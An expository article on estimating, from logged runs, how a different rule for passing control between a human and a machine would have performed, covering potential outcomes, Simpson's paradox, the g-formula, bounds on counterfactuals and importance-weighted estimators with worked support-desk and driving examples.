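# Counterfactual evaluation of human-machine switching policies from logged trajectories

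## What does a log of shared control record, and what does it leave out?

Counterfactual evaluation of human-machine switching policies tries to estimate, from records of past work, how well a task would have gone if control had passed between a person and a machine by a different rule. The task may be a drive, a refund request or a programming job. For example, a car steers itself on the motorway and the driver takes the wheel at the exit, or a support system answers most customers and hands a few to staff. A *switching rule* (or switching policy) is whatever determines who is in control at each moment, such as a threshold in the software or a supervisor's hunch. Organisations that run such systems often want to change the rule, perhaps to hand over earlier or less often. Testing a new rule on live customers or in live traffic costs money and can hurt people, whereas records made under the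 old rule already exist.

A log of shared control records what happened under whichever agent, human or machine, was in control at each step, but not what the other would have achieved from the same state. To specify what is missing, we need a fairly exact description of how two agents share a task.

### Two agents and a rule

*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020) gives the standard description. It treats the problem as a finite-horizon Markov decision process, a model of decisions made over a fixed number of steps, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action. Balazadeh, De and colleagues published the final version of the work in 2022 as *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*.

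A *run* is one attempt at the task from start to end. At step t the task is in some state sₜ, such as the traffic around a car, or a customer's conversation so far together with their order history. The switching rule π uses that state and the previous controller dₜ₋₁ to choose the controller for this step, dₜ = π(sₜ, dₜ₋₁), which is either the human (H) or the machine (M). The controller, not the switching rule, then picks the action aₜ, and p(a | s, d) is the probability that controller d picks action a in state s. The environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the cycle starts again.

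Each step has a cost with three parts:

c(sₜ, aₜ) + k(dₜ) + x(dₜ, dₜ₋₁)

Here c is the environment's cost, such as a collision or a wrong refund, and k is the cost of having that agent in control, which for a human is mostly paid time. The last term, x, is the cost of switching control. A driver who has been looking at a phone, for example, needs a few seconds to take in the road. It is often easier to use a quantity where higher is better, so let Y be the result of a run, say 1 for a resolved complaint and 0 for an unresolved one, minus the control and switching costs. The *value* of a rule, V(π), is the average Y if π governed whole runs. The *logging rule*, μ, is the rule in use when the data were collected, and the *target rule*, π, is the rule whose value we want to know.

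*Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant in which the switching rule is random, so the machine gets control in state s with some probability between 0 and 1. Because the rule sometimes picks the human and sometimes the machine in the same kind of state, the log contains evidence about how both agents act there.

The model makes some strong simplifying assumptions. One is that the environment's response depends on the action and not on who took it, which is false if customers are more patient with a person than with a bot. Another is that each agent behaves the same way however often control switches. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* makes this assumption but notes that people's behavior often does change.

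### One record, field by field

Suppose a support agent, an AI system that handles orders and refunds, is four decision points into a conversation. (A *decision point* is a step at which control could pass from one agent to the other.) A member of staff takes over. A careful log would hold something like this:

| Field | Symbol | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | h₄ | Order paid partly by gift card; customer wants one item refunded; three replies so far |
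| Previous controller | d₃ | Machine |
| Chance of a human takeover, given the history | μ(H \| h₄) | 0.8 |
| Controller | d₄ | Human |
| Action | a₄ | Splits the refund between gift card and credit card |
| Next state | s₅ | Customer accepts, asks about the shipping fee |
| Costs of control and switching | k, x | Four minutes of staff time, one handover |
| Result of the run | Y | Resolved |
| Machine's proposed action | none | Refund everything to the credit card (proposed, never executed) |
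| Result had the machine kept control | Y₄(M; μ) | **Missing** |

The last row is missing in a different sense from a field that somebody forgot to fill in. There was no such event to record. Statisticians handle this with *potential outcomes*: one imagines two results attached to the same decision point, one for each controller, of which the world reveals one. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, carry the idea over to machines that pass predictions to human experts. With G = 1 where the human decides and G = 0 where the machine does, the observed result is

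T = G · T(1) + (1 − G) · T(0)

and whichever term G multiplies by zero drops out of the data. Causal inference has a name for this, the "fundamental problem".

In a run with many steps, the result of a decision also depends on who controls the later steps. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, therefore write the potential outcome with two arguments. In the notation used here, Yₜ(d; π) is the result of the run if controller d takes step t and rule π governs every later step, with the history hₜ held fixed. The *step effect* of deferring (passing control from machine to human at step t) is the expected value of Yₜ(H; π) − Yₜ(M; π) given hₜ. The paper conditions on the whole recorded history, not just the current state, so it needs no Markov assumption. This matters because a support agent may be reacting to something the customer wrote ten messages ago.

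The machine's chance of failure alone does not show how much a handoff would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe two moments at which an agent is equally likely to fail if it carries on. A handoff rescues the task in the first case but not in the second, where the task is already lost. They also point out that ordinary logs record only the result of the action taken, so one cannot work out the benefit of intervening from them without adding assumptions.

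Real logs seldom contain everything in the table. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had twenty people each carry out twenty web tasks alongside a browsing agent. The resulting 400 runs contain more than 4,200 human and agent actions. For each step, the log records the action, who took it, the time and a snapshot of the page. It doesn't record the probability of a takeover, and it hardly could, since people stepped in whenever they chose.

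Software that chooses at random could store the probability of each choice, but the analyst often has to estimate it afterwards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this by fitting classifiers to the logged choices of a system that chose tools and conversational styles, not controllers. It evaluates the system only turn by turn and does not claim an unbiased estimate of the value of whole conversations.

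Even the field that records who was in control can depend on a convention. Tesla's November 2025 safety report attributes a crash to its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), if the system was active within five seconds of the impact. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the US road-safety regulator's reporting window is 30 seconds, and that a surprised driver can take much longer than five seconds to respond. If FSD steers the car into a dangerous situation and hands over control six seconds before the crash, a log that uses Tesla's rule records the crash as a human failure.

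### Logs with one agent and logs with two

Some logs predate shared control. A company about to introduce a machine has records of people doing the job alone. These show how people act in the states they reach by themselves, but contain no machine actions. They also omit the effects of switching, which Straitouri and colleagues warn adds mental load and may therefore worsen human decisions. To capture that change, their training method uses human-only data in a first stage, then data collected while control switches between human and machine in a second.

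Machine-only logs have the opposite problem. The most common example is benchmark runs, in which an agent works through a fixed set of tasks unaided. These runs are easy to produce in bulk, and a reader can find places in them where help might have been useful. But as Sawarni and colleagues say, the runs alone cannot show what the help would have done.

Switched logs are the natural data for evaluating a switching rule because they show both agents at work. However, each agent acts only where the logging rule put it in control. How much this limits the evaluation depends partly on whether the log also holds *shadow actions*, the choices that the agent not in control would have made, recorded but not executed. Palomba and colleagues separate two cases. If the log includes the machine's predictions even for the cases it passed on, and the right answers are known, one can score the machine on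 exactly the cases the human handled, which fills in the missing outcomes. If the log has the machine's predictions only where the machine decided, comparing the machine with the human requires a further argument.

That convenient first case arises in prediction tasks, where marking an answer right or wrong changes nothing in the world. The support agent's proposal to refund everything to the credit card is also a shadow action, but it gives us much less information about the outcome. Nobody sent the message, so we don't have the customer's reply, which we would need to know how the conversation would have ended.

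A log can also record every action without showing which actions belong to the same run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from its public API. The company can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but it can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions. One can therefore use the API data to count how often a human was involved, but not to match a result to the run that produced it.

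### The support agent's thousand decisions

In a small example of a switched log, a support agent faces 1,000 decision points, of which 800 are routine and 200 are tangled (several orders, a disputed charge, a policy with exceptions). Staff take over with probability 0.1 at a routine point and 0.8 at a tangled one. The numbers below are expected averages and exclude any charge for staff time.

| | Points | Human handles | Human success rate | Machine handles | Machine success rate |
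|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 80 | 97% | 720 | 95% |
| Tangled | 200 | 160 | 60% | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | **72.3%** | 760 | **92.1%** |

Staff do better than the machine at both routine and tangled points. If staff handled all 1,000 points, the success rate would be 89.6%, compared with 84.0% if the machine handled them all. But a manager who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that staff are making things worse by about 20 percentage points, and may well stop the handovers.

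The bottom row compares two different workloads. Two thirds of the points that staff took are tangled, against about one in twenty of the machine's. On the 240 points that staff took, the machine would have succeeded 58.3% of the time, so staff raised the success rate there by 14.0 percentage points, to 72.3%. The machine succeeded on 92.1% of its own points, 33.8 percentage points more than it would have on the staff's, because its own were far easier. The raw gap of −19.8 percentage points is the sum of the 14.0 gain from staff and the −33.8 difference due to difficulty.

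The same arithmetic shows that the effect of deferring depends on which decisions are counted. It is 14.0 points on the decisions that staff took (the average effect on the treated), would have been 2.9 points on those the machine kept, and is 5.6 points across all 1,000. A rule that defers more often than the old one will mostly add cases where deferring helps less.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association within every subgroup disappears or, as in the support log, reverses in the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives Simpson's original 1951 figures, in which the association disappears. A treatment and a control both succeed half the time overall, but the treatment does better among men (about 61% to 57%) and among women (44% to 40%).

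We can correct this by comparing the two agents within each group, then averaging the differences weighted by group size, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points. This works because, in the example, takeovers depended only on whether the point was routine or tangled, and the log records which it was. If staff had also reacted to something unrecorded, such as a customer's tone on the phone, the comparisons within each group would be misleading in the same way.

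The ranking of the rules changes when staff time is counted. Deferring to the human at every tangled point and no others would give 88.0% success with 200 takeovers, whereas the logged rule gives 87.4% with 240. Compared with deferring only at tangled points, all-human control would add 16 successes but require 800 more takeovers. Those 800 aren't worthwhile if the staff time for one takeover is worth at least a fiftieth of a success. The 200 at tangled points are worthwhile until that value reaches a fifth of a success.

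The same problem appears in real driving data. In Tesla's published figures for July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot, its earlier driver-assistance system, had a crash rate on average 43% lower than its cars under manual control with active safety features on. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, pointed out that 93% of Autopilot's distance was on fast roads, against 30% for manual driving. In a separate study of ordinary drivers, crashes per mile were about twice as common off the freeway. After he adjusted for road type, the 43% advantage shrank to 10%. The 10% is rough because he had to assume that the twofold ratio also held for Teslas, but most of the advantage clearly came from the difference in roads.

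The company's later report does separate highways from other roads. Tesla calls its comparison between system-driven and manually driven cars in its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid". Using one fleet removes some differences between vehicles, but it does not make driving conditions the same. Koopman notes reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is also hard on human drivers, so those difficult miles are counted as manual driving. He thinks a fair comparison might find the system safer or more dangerous than manual driving, and that we can't determine which from the published figures.

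In both examples the machine has the easy work, and people do tend to step in where things are going badly. Guo and colleagues' participants took over when the agent clicked the wrong element or got stuck in a loop, and sometimes in advance, to prevent an irreversible mistake. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code sessions, both users' interruptions and the agent's requests for clarification become more frequent as tasks get more complex. But the bias can also favor the human. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones, probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Such involvement is often only approval, not control, but a raw comparison in such a log would still credit the human with the easy cases.

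### From a single decision to a run

If every decision point were a separate customer, the 89.6% would need no further analysis. Machine-learning researchers call that simpler problem a contextual bandit. In *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) describe using a log of contexts, actions and rewards to estimate what would have happened if another policy had been in use when the data were collected. That estimate can serve as a forecast only if the stream of cases stays the same.

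Within a run, the controller's actions help determine which cases come next. A clumsy reply makes the next case tangled. The 89.6% figure rests on the unstated assumption that the mix stays at 800 routine and 200 tangled cases, but the mix might be quite different under all-human control.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every conversation has two decision points, the first is always routine, and the conversation succeeds if the second goes well. The second point is tangled 30% of the time after a machine reply and 10% of the time after a human reply. The success rates at each point are those in the table. At the first point alone, a human's success rate is 2 percentage points higher than the machine's. Having a human take that point raises the success rate of the whole conversation by more. If the machine handles the second point, the rate rises from 78.5% to 89.5%,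 a gain of 11.0 points. If a human handles it, the rate rises from 85.9% to 93.3%. This gain is smaller, at 7.4 points, because a human can resolve some of the tangles that the machine's first reply created. Under the logging rule, where staff take over at most tangled points but few routine ones, the gain is 7.8 points.

All three gains are correct. Each is a step effect with a different rule for what comes after, and the log directly reflects only the last of them. Step effects also can't simply be added together. Compared with a machine that handles everything, a human at the first point alone adds 11.0 points and a human at the second point alone adds 7.4. These sum to 18.4, but a human at both adds 14.8. Sawarni and colleagues note that summing effects at single steps does not generally give the gain from a whole switching rule.

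The difficulty is visible in the equation for the expected cost of giving control to d in state s, here in the form used by Straitouri and colleagues, who leave out the charge for switching:

Q(s, d) = k(d) + Σₐ p(a | s, d) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [c(s, a) + v(s′)]

The term v(s′) stands for the cost of everything that happens after the next state, under the target rule. A log can contain thousands of examples of the step from s to s′, but it records only what happened afterward under the logging rule. Two rules can also produce runs with different numbers of decision points. In Sawarni and colleagues' customer-support experiments, reviewing one proposed database operation may change how many more the agent proposes before it finishes.

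Credit is also harder to assign when a run has many steps. Some people in Guo and colleagues' study took over rarely and late, then kept control to the end. Whoever takes over at step nine starts from the result of someone else's first eight steps, good or bad. If the log attributes each run to the agent that finished it, the human gets the blame for the machine's earlier loops and wrong turns, and the credit for its useful early work.

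## What must hold before a log can show how another switching rule would have done?

People who ask whether deferring to a human is worthwhile may want any of three quantities. A shift manager looking at one open ticket wants the step effect of handing it to a human now. A product team choosing between two designs wants the value of each rule, V(π). A finance director asking whether human cover is worth paying for wants the *gain*, V(π) − V(π₀), where π₀ never defers.

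### Why the three quantities differ

Suppose every run has exactly two decision points.

| Human takes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 0.50 |
| Step 1 only | 0.70 |
| Step 2 only | 0.75 |
| Both steps | 0.80 |

Deferring at step 1 adds 0.20 if the machine controls step 2, but only 0.05 if a human does. If a coin toss decides who controls step 2, the average effect is 0.125.

As in the earlier support conversations, adding the separate effects overstates the joint gain. The effects of 0.20 and 0.25 sum to 0.45, but deferring at both steps adds only 0.30.

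Step effects do add up if each one assumes the right continuation. Sawarni and colleagues use an identity that turns the average result in a log into the value of a deterministic target rule:

V(π) = E_μ[ Y + Σₜ (π(hₜ) − Aₜ) · b(hₜ; π) ]

Here E_μ is the average over runs under the logging rule, Aₜ is 1 if a human took step t and 0 if the machine did, π(hₜ) is the target rule's choice, coded the same way, and b(hₜ; π) is the step effect when π makes every later choice. The identity replaces the logging rule with the target rule one step at a time, starting with the last step.

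Suppose a coin toss chose the controller at both steps, so that the average success rate in the log is 0.6875, and the target rule defers to the human at both. The machine controlled step 2 in half the runs. A human at that step would have raised the success rate by 0.25 if the machine had taken step 1 and by 0.10 if a human had, or 0.175 on average. The correction is half of that, 0.0875, which brings the running total to 0.775. The machine also controlled step 1 in half the runs. With a human now taking step 2, a human at step 1 would have added 0.05, so the correction is 0.025 and the total is 0.80.

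Reported step effects are usually averages over a group of decision points, such as every proposed order cancellation. Sawarni and colleagues average over the histories that arose under the logging rule, even when they assume a different rule is followed afterwards. This gives an average gain per decision, but a rule's gain is measured per run, and a new rule may lead to more or fewer proposed cancellations in each run.

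### Five assumptions

A log recorded under one switching rule can't show how another would have done unless we assume some link between the two. Dawid and Didelez (2010) make this point in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* and warn that the conclusions will be highly sensitive to the link chosen. Sawarni and colleagues list four standard assumptions. A fifth, that the agents behave the same under both rules, often goes unstated.

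In the table, D₁ and D₂ are the controllers recorded in the log, d₁ and d₂ are any controllers we want to ask about, and s₂ is the new information logged between the two steps. Brackets mark potential outcomes, so s₂(d₁) is what would have appeared between the steps if d₁ had controlled the first step. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". All runs start in the same state.

| Assumption | Formal statement | In plain words |
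|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If D₁ = d₁, then s₂ = s₂(d₁). If also D₂ = d₂, then Y = Y(d₁, d₂) | The recorded result is the one that assigning those controllers would have produced |
| Sequential exchangeability | {s₂(d₁), Y(d₁, d₂)} ⊥ D₁, and Y(d₁, d₂) ⊥ D₂ given D₁ = d₁ and s₂ | Among runs with the same recorded history, the human's were neither harder nor easier |
| Overlap | If history h can occur under π and π(d \| h) > 0, then μ(d \| h) > 0 | The logging rule sometimes made every choice that the target rule would make |
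| No interference | Run i's result depends only on the controllers in run i | Deferring in one run leaves the others alone |
| Stable agents | P(sₜ₊₁ \| hₜ, dₜ) and P(Y \| h₂, d₂) are the same under π and μ | Given the same history, each agent acts as before and gets the same response |

**Consistency** depends on what "a human took over" covers. The assumption is reasonable at a support desk where every escalation goes to the same trained team through the same screen. It fails if experienced staff handled the logged takeovers and the new rule will send new ones to a night contractor. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a patient who would survive a heart transplant under one surgeon but not under another, so "the effect of a transplant" has no definite meaning. Differences between versions don't matter if all versions have the same effect. A log that names the person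 who took over allows some comparison between versions, but only those the log distinguishes.

**Sequential exchangeability** holds by design when software picks the controller using only logged fields and a random number. *gfoRmula* (2019), the documentation of a statistical package for such problems, says that we can expect it where an experiment physically randomises the choice at each step, even if the odds depend on the history. It fails when a safety driver grabs the wheel because she has seen a child between two parked cars and the log holds only the car's speed and lane position. Automated switching is no guarantee either. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that technology companies' automated policies also depend on features that nobody logs. They think the assumption almost always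 fails in observational data where the logging rule is unknown. (Bounds can sometimes replace a single estimate when it does.)

The log cannot show whether the assumption holds, because the assumption concerns results under the controller who was not chosen. *Deep Bayesian Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes with a Long Follow-up Time* (2021) states that neither this assumption nor consistency can be verified statistically. However, Tian and Pearl (2013) observe in *Probabilities of Causation* that comparing experimental with non-experimental data can test the one-step version. If staff succeed on 60% of the tangled cases they choose and 75% of the tangled cases assigned to them at random, something outside the log influenced their choices.

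**Overlap** is the one assumption we can largely check by counting. In the earlier support log, staff took a tenth of the routine points and four fifths of the tangled ones, so the data cover any rule based on that distinction. If software defers exactly when the machine's confidence is below 0.7, the log contains no human decisions above 0.7, so it can't show how a threshold of 0.8 would have done without further assumptions about behavior near the cutoff.

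Overlap must hold for whole histories. If a company allowed only one takeover per conversation, its log would contain humans and machines at both steps and would give the success rates 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75 in the example, but not the 0.80. Every choice the target rule makes must be present in the log, though the log may also contain choices the rule never makes. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, print this condition the other way round, which would allow target rules that make choices absent from the log. A count of zero may mean that a choice was impossible or just that it was rare, and Dawid and Didelez point out that a tiny positive probability may be too small to estimate well.

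**Interference** is a practical problem wherever people are scarce. Coding agents that work in separate sandboxes, with an automated reviewer that can run any number of copies, have almost none. But suppose two staff members each need ten minutes per takeover, so together they can handle twelve customers an hour. The logging rule sends them eight an hour, and the target rule would send fifteen. The queue would then grow by three customers every hour, and customers would wait longer than any in the log did. Comparing busy and quiet hours in the log may reveal the problem, but it can't show how large the problem would be at a load that never occurred. Measuring that would require varying the deferral rate over whole shifts.

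The **stable agents** condition is plausible if the machine's software is frozen and the new rule changes only a few handovers that staff would hardly notice. It fails if a driver who gets ten takeover requests an hour watches the road but one who gets a single request a month does not. Dawid and Didelez give the example of home tutoring, which may work differently when a school imposes it than when the pupil asks for it. Their own condition, *stability*, covers hidden confounding as well as changes in behavior. They show that data from a single rule can never establish stability, because it is a claim about how two rules relate.

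Even perfect randomisation doesn't guarantee that people will behave the same way under another switching rule. Assigning control by coin toss makes the human's cases comparable to the machine's, but the log records how people act when they may be called on at random at any moment. Some adaptation is harmless, such as tiring after three takeovers in a row, because the recorded history already includes those takeovers. Reactions to the rule itself are a problem. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* leaves them out, though its results could be adapted if behaviour changes smoothly.

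### The formula for two steps

If all five assumptions hold, we can write the value of a target rule using only quantities from the log. Let the rule give the first step to d₁ and the second to π₂(s₂), which may depend on what has happened in between.

1. V(π) = E[Y(d₁, π₂(s₂(d₁)))]. No interference lets us write the result as a function of this run's controllers alone. Stable agents lets us use the same potential outcomes under the target rule as under the logging rule.
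2. = E[Y(d₁, π₂(s₂(d₁))) | D₁ = d₁]. By exchangeability at step 1, runs in which d₁ really took the first step represent all runs. Overlap ensures that there are some.
3. = Σₛ P(s₂ = s | D₁ = d₁) · E[Y(d₁, π₂(s)) | D₁ = d₁, s₂ = s]. This splits the average by what happened between the steps. Consistency lets us replace s₂(d₁) with the recorded s₂.
4. = Σₛ P(s₂ = s | D₁ = d₁) · E[Y(d₁, π₂(s)) | D₁ = d₁, s₂ = s, D₂ = π₂(s)]. This uses exchangeability and overlap again, now at step 2.
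5. = Σₛ P(s₂ = s | D₁ = d₁) · E[Y | D₁ = d₁, s₂ = s, D₂ = π₂(s)]. Consistency replaces the potential result with the recorded one.

The last line is the *g-formula*, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014), the g stands for "generalized" treatment regimes, which include rules that react to what has happened so far. Statisticians say the assumptions *identify* V(π), meaning that an unlimited log would determine it exactly.

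In the example, suppose the second decision point is tangled in 50% of runs after a machine's first step and in 25% after a human's. The machine succeeds at 90% of routine points and 10% of tangled ones, while the human succeeds at 85% of routine points and 65% of tangled ones. By the formula, a human followed by a machine succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. The same calculation gives the other three rates in the table.

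Two choices of controller at step 1 and four ways of responding to s₂ make eight possible rules. The table lists only the four that ignore s₂, which leaves out the best rule. That rule uses a human at step 1, and at step 2 only if the point is tangled. It succeeds 83.75% of the time, more often than deferring to the human at both steps, and averages 1.25 takeovers per run instead of two.

A raw comparison is misleading here, as it was in the support log. Suppose staff took over at 10% of routine second points and 80% of tangled ones. Among runs that the machine began, 67.2% then succeed with a takeover at step 2 and 75.5% succeed without one, so takeovers seem to lower success by about 8 percentage points when they actually raise it by 25.

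Comparing like with like, the earlier correction, here means comparing only runs with the same s₂. That works for step 2 but gives the wrong estimate for step 1. In this example, a human at step 1 helps only by preventing tangles, so the 20-point effect disappears when we compare runs with equally tangled second points and the same second controller. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe how Robins proved that, in general, when an intermediate condition both results from earlier treatment and influences later treatment, standard regression can give the wrong answer whether or not it adjusts for that condition. The g-formula avoids the problem by holding s₂ fixed when it compares controllers at step 2, and letting s₂ vary with the first controller.

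Exchangeability can also be somewhat weaker than in the table. Richardson and Rotnitzky discuss a study of formaldehyde in which workers with sensitive eyes avoided exposed jobs and were also more likely to quit. Nobody recorded eye sensitivity, but it did not affect survival, so the formula still gives the right death rate, though it would give the wrong answer about how exposure affects quitting. Similarly, an unrecorded factor that makes staff more likely to step in, and also adds a meaningless flag to the ticket, need not bias an estimate of how many tickets they resolve.

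For longer runs, the steps of the derivation repeat at each decision point. Dawid and Didelez show that one can calculate backward from the last decision, as in dynamic programming. This is hard in practice because a run with twenty two-way decisions has over a million possible sequences of controllers, before counting what customers say in between.

### Would this run have been saved?

After a failure, people usually want to know whether that particular run would have succeeded if a human had taken over. Parbhoo and colleagues separate such retrospective questions from prospective ones about new cases, which off-policy evaluation normally answers. The five assumptions are enough to answer prospective questions but not, in general, retrospective ones.

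Two hypothetical worlds, each with 100 runs, show why. Deferring here means giving both steps to a human.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds either way | 50 | 30 |
| Deferring saves the run | 30 | 50 |
| Deferring ruins the run | 0 | 20 |
| Run fails either way | 20 | 0 |
| Successes without deferring | 50 | 50 |
| Successes with deferring | 80 | 80 |

No log can distinguish the two worlds, and neither can a perfect randomised trial, because each run reveals only one of its two results. Yet in world A deferring would have saved 30 of the 50 runs that fail under the machine, and in world B it would have saved all 50. Tian and Pearl prove that, without confounding, the chance that deferring would have saved a failed run lies between

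max(0, p_H − p_M) / (1 − p_M) and min(p_H, 1 − p_M) / (1 − p_M)

where p_H and p_M are the success rates with and without deferral. Here that means between 60% and 100%, and no better bounds are possible without more assumptions.

A more detailed history sometimes narrows the range. At a tangled second point, the success rate is 65% with a human and 10% with the machine. If the machine handled that point and the run failed, the chance that it would have succeeded with a human there is between 61% and 72%. At a routine point, where the rates are 85% and 90%, the same chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

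Under the five assumptions, a log can answer some retrospective questions about groups of runs but can only give bounds for others. We can answer "What share of last month's tangled cases would have succeeded under a human?" because the assumptions make the tangled cases the human handled representative of the rest. We can only give bounds for "What share of last month's failures would a human have saved?" because we are selecting runs by their result under one controller and asking about their result under the other, and the data never show how the two results are related.

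If deferring never ruins a run that would otherwise have succeeded, the true value equals the lower bound. This assumption would rule out world B and make the figure exactly 60%. It's a strong assumption for handovers, since a person who takes over halfway through may undo a plan that was about to work.

The same limit applies to whether the human caused a success. Of the runs that succeed with a human at both steps, between 37.5% and 62.5% would have failed without one, so we can't say whether the human "more probably than not" made the difference. Robins started working on causal inference because lawyers in workers' compensation cases kept asking him whether a chemical had more probably than not caused a worker's illness. Richardson and Rotnitzky report that he and Sander Greenland later proved that epidemiological data can't give the exact probability, even without confounding.

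Even exact transition probabilities don't determine how a particular run would have gone after a different action. That counterfactual keeps the run's luck fixed, such as the customer's mood or the gap in the traffic, and the probabilities don't specify how the same luck would have played out. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a three-state example in which one state leads to two possible next states with known probabilities of 40% and 60%. Once we observe a run that took a different path and ask what would have happened from that state instead, each probability could be anything from 0% to 100%. A popular model of the luck, the Gumbel-max model, gives 35% and 65%. The paper's own method gives exactly 40% and 60%, but only by adding two assumptions, one of which is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in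 the counterfactual world. A follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), also allows for transition probabilities estimated from limited data. It describes a sepsis patient for whom a different dose seems to prevent a bad outcome under the best estimate of those probabilities, but not under others that fit the data.

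## How are logged runs reweighted to evaluate a new rule, and when do the weights fail?

The g-formula requires the probability of everything that might happen between decisions and the success rate after every history. Both are hard to estimate because a log of long conversations rarely contains the same history twice. Reweighting requires neither. It counts some logged runs several times and others not at all, so that the sample resembles one the target rule would have produced. The factor by which each run is counted is its *importance weight*.

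We can reweight the support log of 1,000 decision points by treating each point as a run of one step. Staff handled a tenth of the routine points and succeeded at 77.6 of them on average. Each of those successes counts as ten, so all-human control would give 77.6/0.1 = 776 successes at routine points. Staff handled four fifths of the tangled points and succeeded at 96, which gives 96/0.8 = 120. The total is 896 per 1,000, the same 89.6% as before. For the rule that defers only at tangled points, we use the machine's 684 successes at routine points, where it had control with probability 0.9, and get 684/0.9 + 96/0.8 = 880 successes per 1,000.

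### Why the agents cancel

To get the probability of a longer run, we multiply the probabilities of each choice of controller, each action and each response from the environment:

P_π(run) = p(s₁) · Πₜ π(dₜ | hₜ) · p(aₜ | hₜ, dₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here Πₜ means the product over all steps. Under the logging rule the formula is the same, with μ in place of π. When we divide one by the other, everything they have in common cancels:

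w = P_π(run) / P_μ(run) = Πₜ π(dₜ | hₜ) / μ(dₜ | hₜ)

If we multiply each run's result Y by w, the run counts in proportion to P_μ × (P_π / P_μ) = P_π. The expected value of wY in the log is therefore V(π).

Only switching probabilities remain in the weight, which is convenient because people are hard to model. The algorithm in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* has to learn how each agent acts in each state and how the environment responds, but computing a weight requires only numbers that switching software could log as it runs. If the new rule also replaced the machine with a different model, the weight would again include action probabilities. Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap* that when agents write free text, the old model would almost never have produced most of the new model's actions.

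The human's behavior cancels out of the weights only if it is the same under both rules. In one of the driving simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, the human briefly ignores other cars just after taking control. That lapse doesn't make the weights wrong if it also follows the handovers in the log. Suppose, however, that staff split a refund correctly 80% of the time in the log but would do so only 60% of the time under the new rule, because it hands them control so rarely that they forget the refund policy. A run with a correct split should then get a weight a quarter smaller than the one we compute, and we can't detect the error from the log.

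### Three ways to take the average

The table lists three common ways to turn weights into an estimate. In it, n is the number of runs, wᵢ is the weight of run i, wᵢₜ is the product of that weight's factors up to step t, and rᵢₜ is the part of run i's result that arises at step t. The entries in the bias column hold if there is overlap and the switching probabilities are known.

| Estimator | Formula | Bias | Variance |
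|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ | None | High, and can grow exponentially with the length of the run |
| Per-decision | (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ | None | Often lower than ordinary, but not always |
| Self-normalised | Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ | Some, but it vanishes as the log grows | Usually much lower |

The ordinary estimator is sensitive to how many heavily weighted runs happen to be in the log. Suppose staff had happened to get 91 routine points instead of 80. At the same 97% success rate, the ordinary estimate for all-human control would be 88.27/0.1 + 120, or about 1,003 successes per 1,000 points, which is impossible. The self-normalised estimator divides by the total weight, 1,110, instead of by 1,000, and gives 90.3%. In a log of this size, the standard error is about 8.4 percentage points for the ordinary estimator and 1.9 for the self-normalised one. The self-normalised estimator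 is slightly biased, but most analysts would accept that in exchange for the smaller standard error.

The per-decision estimator weights each cost using only the choices made up to that point, because later choices can't change it. It multiplies the staff time for a takeover at step 2 by the weights for steps 1 and 2, but not by those for the eighteen later steps. This helps less with support conversations, where we learn only at the end whether the complaint was resolved.

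Per-decision weighting can even increase variance. Suppose every run loses one point at step 1 and gets it back at step 2. The total is always zero, so the ordinary estimator is always exactly right, whereas the per-decision estimator gives the two steps different weights and adds noise. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, constructed a two-step problem in which the per-decision variance is about twice the ordinary one (0.245 against 0.12). They also proved that per-decision weighting reduces variance under a correlation condition, which they expect to hold when the target rule tends to produce the runs with higher rewards.

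### How many runs are left

A log may contain thousands of runs and still support an estimate with only a handful. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) explains effective sample size as the number of evenly weighted observations whose average would be as noisy as the weighted one. In the support log, the 1,000 points have an effective sample size of about 878 for the rule that defers only at tangled points, which is close to what staff already did. For all-human control it is about 121, because most of the weight is on 80 routine points that each count ten times.

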